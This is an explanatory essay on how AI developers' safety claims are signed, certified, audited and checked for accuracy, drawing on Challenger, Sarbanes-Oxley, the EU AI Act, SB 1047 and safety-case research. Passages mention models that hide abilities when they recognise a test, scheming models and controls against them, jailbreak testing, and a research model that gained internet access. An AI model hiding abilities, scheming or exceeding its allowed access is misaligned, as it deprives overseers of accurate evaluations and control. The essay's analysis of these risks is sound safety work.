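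People who have to sign something also have a reason to check it first. McDonald recalled saying that if anything went wrong, he wouldn't want to be the one who had to "stand in front of a board of inquiry" and explain the launch, according to Newser's *Engineer Who Tried to Stop Challenger Launch Dies*. Some signatures also make the signer personally liable, though the one on the fax didn't. Nobody faced charges over it, and Thiokol gave up $10 million in fees without admitting liability.

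McDonald noticed that NASA had reversed the burden of proof. Thiokol had always had to show that a launch was safe, but now it had to prove that this one would fail, which it couldn't do. A form can prevent this reversal by requiring the signer to affirm evidence of safety, as in "I have evidence that the seals will hold at this temperature." Nobody at Thiokol could honestly have signed that statement, though almost anyone could have signed "I know of no proof that they will fail."

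The signature failed as a safeguard because NASA needed one from Thiokol, not from McDonald in particular, so someone more senior could sign when he refused. The fax didn't mention his refusal, and the officials who made the final decision never learned that the engineers had objected. According to a radio report carried by GPB, McDonald had to tell the commission himself at a closed hearing, after a NASA official had glossed over the engineers' opposition. A better rule would have specified whose signature counted and required Thiokol to report any refusal along with the approval.

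### Signing the accounts

US law gives much more weight to a signature on a company's accounts. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to sign two certifications with every quarterly and annual report.

In the first, under section 302, the officers say that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of an important fact, omits no important fact whose absence would make it misleading, and fairly presents the company's finances. They accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, which include the procedures for reporting bad news to top executives. They confirm that they have evaluated those controls and have told the auditors about any serious weakness and any fraud by managers.

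The part about controls makes it harder for a company to meet a standard of honest belief by keeping its executives ignorant. An officer who says "nobody told me" now has to explain why the procedures they vouched for didn't work. An AI executive who had to certify a safety claim this way would have to set up a procedure for being told about a tester's unexplained dosing error.

The second certification, under section 906, is shorter and carries criminal penalties. An officer who signs it knowing that the report is false faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if they sign wilfully. That knowledge is hard to prove. The first chief executive tried under the act was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Five of its former chief financial officers pleaded guilty. Scrushy said he hadn't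 known, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him.

Officers risk prison only for dishonesty, but they can lose money without having done anything wrong. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, section 304 makes both officers repay their bonuses, and any profit on selling the company's shares, from the year after the faulty report. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that this applies even if the misconduct was somebody else's. The same division seems sensible for AI safety, since few people would agree to sign if an honest mistake could put them in prison, and a signature is not worth much if the signer loses nothing when it is wrong.

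Anthropic's chief executive has to make these certifications now that the company's shares are listed. Section 302 covers the whole report, including any statements to investors about the dangers of the company's models. He therefore personally certifies a sentence about safety if it appears in a quarterly report, but not if it appears in a system card.

### The European declaration of conformity

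Under the EU AI Act, a signature commits the company more than the person who signs. The act requires a declaration of conformity for each "high-risk" system, a category that includes software for screening job applicants and AI in certain regulated products. In the declaration, the provider (roughly, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) states that the system meets the act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. By drawing up the declaration, the provider "shall assume responsibility for compliance", according to the European Commission's *Article 47*. The provider must keep the declaration for 10 years and update it when necessary.

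The act's *Annex V EU declaration of conformity* specifies the contents:

1. The system's name, type and any other reference needed to identify it.
2. The name and address of the provider or its representative.
3. A statement that the provider issues the declaration under its sole responsibility.
4. A statement that the system conforms with the act and with any other EU law that requires such a declaration.
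5. If the system processes personal data, a statement that it complies with EU data protection law.
6. The technical standards or specifications on which the provider bases its claim.
7. If an outside body assessed the system, the body's name and number, the procedure it followed and the certificate it issued.
8. The place and date, and the signer's name, function and signature, with an indication of whom they signed for.

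Nothing in this list refers to knowledge or belief. If a provider declares that its tool for screening applicants meets the accuracy requirement, and it doesn't, the declaration is false even if the provider tested the tool honestly. In this respect the provider is like a seller who has given a warranty. But the act mostly requires suitable tests, records and oversight, so a system can meet every requirement and still reject a good candidate. The declaration also doesn't entitle that candidate to payment. Under the act itself, the company can be fined up to the same maximum as developers of general-purpose models, but the person who signed faces no penalty.

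The declaration is weak on independence because most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess themselves. Outside assessment is required mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed it under older safety laws. Developers of general-purpose models may not have to sign a declaration. If a software company builds a recruitment tool on Claude, that company signs the declaration, although it depends on Anthropic for much of what it needs to know about the model.

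No company has yet had to sign one. The duty was to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

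### How sure an auditor is

Auditors sign their conclusions at two levels of confidence. For "reasonable assurance", the level for a company's annual accounts, they gather enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, then state that in their opinion the accounts give a fair picture. For "limited assurance", which is common for quarterly accounts, they do much less, mainly asking questions and comparing figures. They say only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest the accounts are wrong. Neither is a guarantee, and a reader who doesn't know the convention could easily miss the difference.

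Reasonable assurance can be explained with a simple formula. The risk that an auditor approves accounts with a serious error in them is the chance that such an error arises, times the chance that the company's controls miss it, times the chance that the audit misses it too. If the first chance is 50% and the second is 40%, an auditor who wants an overall risk of 5% must test enough to reduce the third to 25% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05). If the company's controls are useless, the auditor must reduce it to 10%, which takes far more testing.

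Nobody has a good estimate of the last number for a frontier model. Developers have much less experience of how often a few weeks of testing reveal a dangerous ability than auditors have of how often a sample of invoices reveals a false one, and a model that recognizes the test may hide the ability. Anthropic's report that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak therefore resembles limited assurance, in which an auditor reports having looked and found no problem. METR's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low is closer in form to an auditor's positive opinion, but AI evaluators have no agreed standard for how much evidence such a conclusion needs.

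### The oath in SB 1047

In 2024 California nearly required AI executives to sign assurances about their models' safety. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million to train, and to some modified versions of them. It addressed "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

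Under the June version, which appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a developer had to adopt a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer wouldn't produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Every year, its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to certify under penalty of perjury that the developer had complied with the law. Each new model also needed a certificate within 30 days of release.

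The officer had to describe the critical harms that the model might cause and the risk that the safety protocol wouldn't prevent them. The officer also had to explain how they had checked the developer's compliance, listing the materials they had reviewed, the tests behind the certificate, and the contact details of any outsiders they had relied on. This second requirement was the best idea in the bill, because an executive who planned to sign after reading only a two-page summary would have had to disclose that to the state under oath.

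Many people in the industry objected that nobody can swear to an uncertain future. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote to Wiener that officers would face "an untenable challenge" in deciding which risks to mention and how to describe them. They might be prosecuted for leaving out some terrible but remote possibility. Their lawyers would tell them to mention everything, which would make the certificates less informative. An earlier draft of the bill exempted less capable models from most of the duties. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that, to use the exemption, developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models.

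Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) answers that a person commits perjury in California only by wilfully stating something they know to be false. It quotes Wiener: "Incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury." The bill also defined reasonable assurance as less than "full certainty or practical certainty". The R Street signatories' draft excused a developer that mistakenly claimed the exemption in good faith, as long as it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied.

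An officer can swear to the documents they read, the beliefs they hold and the tests the developer ran, because these are facts about the present or the past. They can also swear to an estimate, such as "I put the risk that our protocol fails at about 1 in 1,000." The officer hasn't lied just because the protocol later fails, but they have if an internal email shows that they really thought the risk was 1 in 20.

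The account of perjury in Brookings is a little too reassuring. California's Penal Code also treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker doesn't know to be true as equivalent to a statement the speaker knows to be false. Honest belief is still a defence. But an officer who wrote "Our protocol is sufficient" with no idea whether it was could have been liable for perjury, while one who wrote "I believe it is sufficient, because of these tests" would have been safe if both parts were true. The threat of perjury would therefore have encouraged officers to state their confidence and their evidence, which is what readers need.

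The worry about endless lists of risks is better founded, because company filings to investors already contain many such lists. The bill partly addressed this by requiring officers to assess how large the harms were and how likely the protocol was to fail. An officer who listed forty dangers without saying which ones mattered would not really have made that assessment.

Wiener amended the bill in August, after discussions with the industry and others. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for one of the bill's sponsors, explains that the amendments removed the oath. The certificate became a "statement of compliance", subject only to existing law on giving false documents to public agencies. "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", the care a reasonable person would have taken in that situation.

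The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" shifted the test from how good the evidence is to what the developer did. Suppose a developer tries every known method of checking whether its model is hiding dangerous abilities, and all of them are unreliable. It has taken reasonable care, but it may well lack reasonable assurance. The June text would have given it a strong reason to hold the model back, while the August text would have given it a better argument for going ahead. Brookings concludes that the amendment probably made the bill less rigorous but its legal effect more certain, because courts have been deciding what counts as reasonable care for centuries.

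The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) still banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The signed statement covered compliance with that ban, so an officer who signed it would have implied that they thought the model didn't pose such a risk.

The final bill was also stronger on independence. The June version required a certificate from an outside auditor only from 2028. The final version required an outside audit every year from 2026, with a report signed by the lead auditor. Auditors could not knowingly misrepresent anything important, and the Attorney General could seek fines against those who broke the rules, up to $10 million in total for related violations. The legislature removed the requirement for an executive's oath but made an outside auditor sign two years earlier, which was arguably a good trade for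 the public.

It conceded more on the consequences for a signer who was wrong. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum civil penalty would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for later ones. But after the August amendments, the Attorney General could seek these penalties only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, so a careless statement about a model that hadn't yet hurt anybody would have cost the developer very little.

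Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires neither an officer's certificate nor an outside audit.

### Who approves frontier models now

Without such a law, developers decide for themselves who approves a safety conclusion. At Anthropic, the company's experts draft each Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, then approve the report. They also have the final say on whether the assessment is adequate and on any model development or release plans that rely on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report only afterwards. Both must explicitly approve it if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies'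 models already pose.

That exception is well chosen, because "others are just as dangerous" is the argument that a company under competitive pressure would most like to believe. In other cases, the two people who approve the report are not independent. Anthropic bars its outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, but its chief executive has one. The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it in doubtful cases, approves decisions to build or release models, and receives complaints that the company has broken the policy. If a complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

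Approving a report is also different from certifying it. The policy doesn't require the chief executive to state that, to his knowledge, the report is accurate and leaves out nothing important, or to describe what he read before approving it. It sets no consequence for either person if the report turns out to be badly wrong.

Anthropic does better at making objections hard to suppress. At least 200 employees must receive the complete Risk Report, and staff can report violations anonymously. The company promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. McDonald's objection at Thiokol didn't reach the people who made the decision. An Anthropic engineer who disagreed with a Risk Report could at least check its contents and complain to someone outside their own chain of command.

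Outside reviewers sometimes see the report too. A full external review is required if the report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the conclusions. After Anthropic's declaration in November, this rule may soon apply. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers get 30 days, and apart from confidential details they may publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

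These are good rules, but the reviewers only give an opinion and don't have a veto. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. Anthropic could pass this review and still have reached the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI involves more people in the decision. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can overrule the decision. The committee is part of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and can halt a release under agreements OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. On paper, this is a more independent check than Anthropic has on an ordinary Risk Report. But the advisory group judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range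 autonomy without having a robust test for that ability, and outsiders cannot see how hard the committee questions such judgements.

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework requires internal governance bodies to find the safety case adequate before a model that has reached a critical threshold becomes generally available. The framework names no officer whose approval is required. A committee can bring in more expertise than one person has, but if its conclusion is wrong, each member can say that the others were convinced. None of the three companies' policies sets a personal penalty for approving a model that turns out to be dangerous.

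### Certificates from outsiders

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would bring in someone from outside the developer. In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by OpenAI's former policy adviser Miles Brundage, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of frontier companies. The lowest is a short audit of particular systems, and the highest involves continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. These levels are more useful than the accountants' two, because the main doubt about an AI audit is often how much the auditor could see, and a reader who knows that an audit was at the lowest level won't mistake it for an investigation.

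People who audit AI systems may also need protection from their own firms, since a firm that depends on a few rich clients has reason to overrule an engineer who raises objections. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* describes a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan under which AI auditors would enrol with the state. An enrolled auditor could not stop its employees from telling the Attorney General that it was breaking the rules, or punish them for doing so.

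A more controversial idea is to reduce the liability of developers who get a certificate. California's Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. In one version of the bill, if somebody sued a certified developer over an injury, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

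Supporters can point out that developers would then have a reason to invite inspection, and that specialists can update their standards faster than a legislature can. But the cost to injured people could be high. Suppose a model injures ten patients, each of whom loses $2 million, and the presumption cuts a patient's chance of winning in court from 60% to 20%. The developer's expected damages fall from $12 million to $4 million, so the certificate is worth $8 million to the developer even if it makes no patient safer. The patients' expected uncompensated losses double, from $8 million to $16 million. Certification would have to prevent at least half of the injuries to leave patients as a group no worse off.

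How believable a certificate is therefore depends largely on who chooses the certifier and what the certifier risks. If developers can choose among competing certifiers, they have a reason to choose a lenient one. Company auditors are also tempted to be lenient, so Sarbanes-Oxley created a public board to inspect them, barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required a new lead partner after five years. AI certifiers would need similar rules, and their certificates would be more believable if a careless certifier had to pay part of the compensation that injured people could no longer get from the developer. A certifier that is liable only for knowing falsehoods, as auditors mostly would have been under SB 1047, has little reason to be careful. Ordinary negligence law may not make it liable for carelessness either, since the investors in *Caparo* could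 not recover from the auditors whose published work they had relied on.

Certificates also go out of date. A signature on last year's accounts stays useful because the year is over, but a developer can change a hosted model every week. Someone who certified Fable 5 at its launch would have vouched for biology blocks that Anthropic largely removed two months later. An AI certificate should therefore identify the exact version and safeguards it covers, and lapse when the developer changes either in a way that could affect its conclusion.

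## Measuring whether safety claims are accurate

A signature shows who is responsible for a safety claim, but the claim can still be wrong. To judge how far to trust a developer, outsiders have to compare its claims with what happened. This is fairly easy when failures are common and everyone agrees on what counts as one. It is much harder for severe risks, because a developer could underestimate the chance of a catastrophe by a factor of a hundred and still go years without one.

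### Scoring stated confidence

A developer is well calibrated if the claims it makes with 90% confidence prove true about 90% of the time. Suppose it launches ten safeguards and says it is 90% sure that each one will survive its first three months, and nine do. The developer is perfectly calibrated on these ten claims, but because it gave every safeguard the same confidence level, its customers can't tell which one to worry about.

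The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell safe cases from risky ones. For each claim, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the claim held or 0 if it failed, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better. Four developers whose safeguards had the same results might score as follows:

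| What the developer said | Brier score if nine safeguards held and one failed |
|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.090 |
| 99% for all ten | 0.098 |
| 60% for all ten | 0.180 |
| 99% for the nine that held, 10% for the one that failed | 0.001 |

The score also encourages honesty. If a claim's true chance of holding is *q* and the developer states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term doesn't depend on *p*, and the second is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating makes the expected score worse.

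Overstating a safeguard's reliability makes the Brier score only slightly worse when failures are rare. A developer whose safeguards hold 98% of the time, but who claims 99.9%, has understated the risk by a factor of twenty. Its expected score rises by less than 0.0004, too little to notice among a few dozen claims. This hardly matters if a failure would be mildly embarrassing, but a 2% risk of an epidemic calls for completely different decisions than a 0.1% risk. Other scoring rules penalize a confident mistake much more heavily, but they also do so only after a failure has occurred.

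### What a clean record can show

Suppose a developer makes 20 safety claims, each with a 95% chance of holding. All 20 will hold only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so even an excellent developer will probably have at least one failure. An overconfident developer whose claims each have a 90% chance of holding will still get a clean record about 12% of the time. A clean record is therefore only about three times as likely for the better developer. The difference would be fairly clear after 200 claims, with about 10 failures for the better developer and 20 for the other, but no company releases 200 frontier models.

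This also assumes the claims are independent. Developers tend to test one model after another with the same methods, so a single problem those methods miss could make all 20 claims false. And a claim that a model can't help build a weapon may look true for years because nobody capable has tried.

Testing provides many more trials than product launches do. If a system fails at a rate *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of no failures satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. According to this result, known as the rule of three, if a system has no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*.

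A hospital that checks 1,000 discharge letters written by a model and finds no dosing errors can rule out an error rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the model writes 50,000 letters a year, that result is still consistent with up to about 150 errors a year.

Confirming a very low error rate takes a very large test. Pieces Technologies, which settled with Texas over its advertised error rates, claimed fewer than 1 severe hallucination in 100,000. To support that figure by testing alone, a checker would have to review about 300,000 outputs under realistic conditions and find no severe errors. At two minutes each, that is 10,000 hours, or more than five years' work for one person. If the checker found a single severe error, they would have to review about 474,000 outputs in total.

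Realistic test conditions are hard to achieve. A company that tests 300,000 variations on the same 500 patients has something closer to 500 independent trials. If its checkers miss half of the errors, the upper bound on the error rate doubles. No number of trials will help if the model behaves better whenever it recognizes a test.

Attackers cause a further problem because they look for weaknesses instead of making requests at random. Outside testers spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. If each hour counts as one trial, the rule of three excludes a success rate above about one in 333 hours. Attackers of the same skill who spent 100,000 hours could succeed up to about 300 times without contradicting that result, and one success may be enough if the finder shares the jailbreak.

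### The managers' shuttle and the engineers' shuttle

NASA's managers had far too few trials to justify their estimate that a space shuttle flight had a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in disaster. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of Challenger, wrote in an appendix to its report (1986) that working engineers put the risk at roughly 1 in 100. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

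He found a similar spread for the main engines alone. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated a failure rate of 1 in 300, the managers they reported to said 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

The more pessimistic estimates had a basis in experience. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25. He acknowledged that mature rockets fail less often, perhaps 1 time in 50, and that special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant the probability *was* close to 1 or *ought* to be. The officials seem to have treated NASA's duty to protect its astronauts as evidence that it was protecting them.

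NASA flew 24 shuttle missions without a loss before the Challenger disaster. By the rule of three, those flights excluded only failure rates above about 12%. A shuttle with a 1 in 100 risk of failure per flight had a 79% chance of completing all 24, so the record gave almost no evidence of whether the managers or the engineers were right. The loss of Challenger on the 25th flight was strong evidence for the engineers' figure, because 24 successes followed by a loss were nearly 800 times as likely under their figure as under the managers'.

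By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the engineers were right, and about 1 in a million if the managers were.

Hot gas damaged the O-rings on several successful shuttle flights, and NASA officials took the shuttle's survival as a sign that there was still a margin of safety. Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Anyone checking whether safety claims are accurate should therefore record near misses as well as failures.

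### "Hallucination-free" legal research

AI legal research tools make mistakes often enough for outsiders to count them. In 2023 and 2024, publishers sold tools that search a database of real cases before answering, and some advertised this as a cure for hallucinations. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues, in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), tested these promises with 202 questions fixed in advance. Some were ordinary research questions, some depended on a particular court or a recent change in the law, some asked for simple facts, and some contained a false premise, to see whether the tool would correct it. The researchers graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it.

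Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 17% of the questions, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool hallucinated on 33%. GPT-4, a general chatbot model with no legal database, hallucinated on 43%, so the database reduced hallucinations but fell far short of eliminating them. Lexis+ AI gave an accurate and supported answer to 65% of the questions, while Ask Practical Law AI gave an incomplete answer or none to more than 60%.

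A sample of 202 was large enough for this purpose. The margin of error on the 17% figure is about five percentage points either way, so the range excludes zero. One clear failure can refute a developer's claim that it never fails, and a few dozen can refute a claim that it fails rarely.

The companies had some answers. LexisNexis had promised only that its linked citations would be free of hallucinations, so the promise may have been literally true even when the tool linked to a real case and misdescribed what the court decided. A busy lawyer would surely have expected more. Thomson Reuters said its own tests had found about 90% accuracy on the questions its customers typically ask. The researchers had deliberately included hard questions, so both results could be right. The dispute was difficult to resolve because neither company had specified beforehand which questions its claim covered.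 The researchers also tested products from 2024, and current models may do much better.

### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has much more evidence. Fortune reported in November that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

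If human drivers would have been in 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, Waymo's cars would have been in about 180. Luck typically moves a count of that size by about 13 in either direction, so it can't explain the gap.

The human benchmark is a bigger source of doubt than chance. Waymo chooses where its cars operate, so a fair comparison has to use human crashes on similar streets. People also don't report many minor crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are unless analysts correct for it. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes crash data that outsiders can use to check the calculation. That makes its claim more credible than a similar figure from a company that kept its data private.

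The same 270 million miles are enough to show a large fall in injuries, but they establish little about deaths. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death just to show that it was no worse than average.

OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor in the same way, but it counted flags for misbehaviour in a simulation, whereas Waymo counted injuries on real roads. Outsiders also can't repeat OpenAI's count.

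### From evidence to yes or no

Developers cannot run 300,000 realistic trials of a biological attack, and they should not wait for a real one to succeed. For risks like this, a safety case relies on argument instead of counting outcomes. The developer starts with a claim, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence, such as a test result. If every smaller claim is true and the reasoning is valid, the main claim is also true.

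The result is a yes or a no, and readers will want to know how confident to be in it. Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is meant to assess that confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to part of a draft safety case about hacking.

The draft argues that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the draft relies partly on a claim that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim depends on three smaller claims and on the assumption that those three are enough to support it.

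Under Assurance 2.0, the developer first checks that the reasoning is valid and weighs the evidence for each claim. It then looks for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt some part of the argument. For example, staff who followed the emergency procedure in a drill might not follow it in a real emergency. Until the developer resolves this doubt, the affected claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. If some doubt remains, the developer must assess the risk and explicitly accept it.

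Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company join the search for defeaters, because a team trying to show that its system is safe tends to overlook problems. They cite an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system.

The probability calculation comes only after this. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assume that the three claims about the seven-day limit have 60%, 90% and 80% chances of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 43% (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8). If they might not be independent, the cautious method is to add the chances that each is false (40% + 10% + 20% = 70%), which leaves at least a 30% chance that all three are true. Doubt about the linking assumption would reduce both figures.

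Safety cases are fragile because uncertainty compounds across their components. The part of a safety case that Barrett and colleagues studied had only seven components, and each needed 99.3% confidence to give 95% confidence in that part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They suspect this would be very hard to achieve, especially for claims about the future, and a complete safety case has many more components. If every step has to be right, a long argument can look more thorough than a short one but deserve less confidence.

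A developer can make a safety claim more likely to be right by supporting it with separate arguments. If either of two arguments would be enough, and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. But the arguments may share a weakness. For example, if a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, a test of its abilities and a test of its safeguards could both give misleading results.

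The hardest part is finding the percentages to put in. Barrett and colleagues propose automating the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates, by having language models play the experts. Other people can repeat the exercise and inspect the reasoning, which is an improvement on an engineer's guess. But repeatable estimates can still be inaccurate, and models trained on similar text could all make the same mistake. The only way to find out how accurate the method is would be to test it on many questions with known answers, and the questions about catastrophe don't have known answers yet.

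Barrett and colleagues compare safety claims to weather forecasts. If forecasts of sunny weather have been right 19 times out of 20, people can be about 95% confident when the forecaster says tomorrow will be sunny. An AI developer has no comparable record for the claim "this model poses no unacceptable risk". It also lacks a standard like those for car electronics and aircraft software, which define how much safety work a given level of risk requires, so it decides for itself when it has done enough.

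One partial solution is to make a weaker claim. A developer may have little confidence that its model poses no risk of hacking, but much more confidence that the chance of a billion-dollar attack is below 2%.

### OpenAI's safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI still described safety cases as an aspiration. It wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It also acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, it had introduced safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

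OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff, and public release. A model can't move to the next stage until it and its safeguards pass a review. OpenAI has committed to stop training or withhold the release if the evidence falls short, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). But OpenAI's own staff still prepare and review the evidence, under the same board committee as before.

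Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a well-written safety case may no longer show that anybody understands the system. It used to be reasonable to infer this, because people had to understand a system to write a good case for it. Now a rushed team can ask an AI to produce a coherent document that nobody on the team could defend.

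The proposed remedy is a personal statement in which the decision maker shows they can explain the case, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The decision maker must also list what they don't understand and whether those gaps matter. This goes further than the oath in SB 1047, which didn't test an officer's understanding. So far, the proposal's designers have worked through it for a fictional robotics company and devised tests of understanding, but they haven't tried those tests on real executives.

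In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave AI companies less than a 20% chance of producing a "high-assurance" safety case if, within four years, they built AI that outperforms the best human experts. Such a case would have to show that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe was very low, perhaps below 0.25% over its lifetime.

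Part of Greenblatt's reasoning concerns theft, since the company would have to protect its model against the world's most capable governments. The rest mainly concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Greenblatt could imagine very favourable evidence reducing the chance of scheming to about 3%, but he thought there was only about a 15% chance of getting such evidence. Even with it, the company would need to cut the risk about twelvefold to reach 0.25%. It might do so with controls that work even if the model is scheming, but he thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a tenfold reduction by this route would be impractical.

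Greenblatt also distinguishes an 80% chance of being safe from being very confident of safety in 80% of cases. A developer might build a model that is probably safe but have no way to find out whether it is. Better engineering might raise the chance that the model is safe, but the developer would still need better evidence to make a high-assurance safety case.

Greenblatt's figures are personal estimates, and nobody can check them yet. He accepts that a case for keeping the risk below 5% would be more feasible. He also predicts that companies without a good safety case will mostly carry on anyway, with short delays at most, and this is easier to check. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This eleven-day pause shows that OpenAI will sometimes stop, but it is the kind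 of short delay Greenblatt expected. Safety cases will have much more influence if companies say beforehand what they will do when they can't complete one.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

A company's pledge about its own conduct needs a different kind of check, because the company controls most of the outcome. Checking it mainly means finding out whether the company did what it said.

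In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including commitments to test for dangerous abilities, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and report publicly on risks. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues checked all 16 companies against these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a paper they presented at a 2025 conference on AI ethics.

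They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They then looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored each company on each question, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

OpenAI scored highest, at 25 out of 30, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, and the average was about 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%.

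A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Still, for every question about model weights, at least one company had published enough to pass, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

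A pass doesn't always mean much. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them don't make models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company did other things that worked against the same goal. Meta received a pass for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

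The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, about a quarter, largely because the commitments were vague. Companies had promised, for example, to work on "advancing privacy". If two careful readers can't agree whether a company has kept a promise, the company can easily tell itself that it has.

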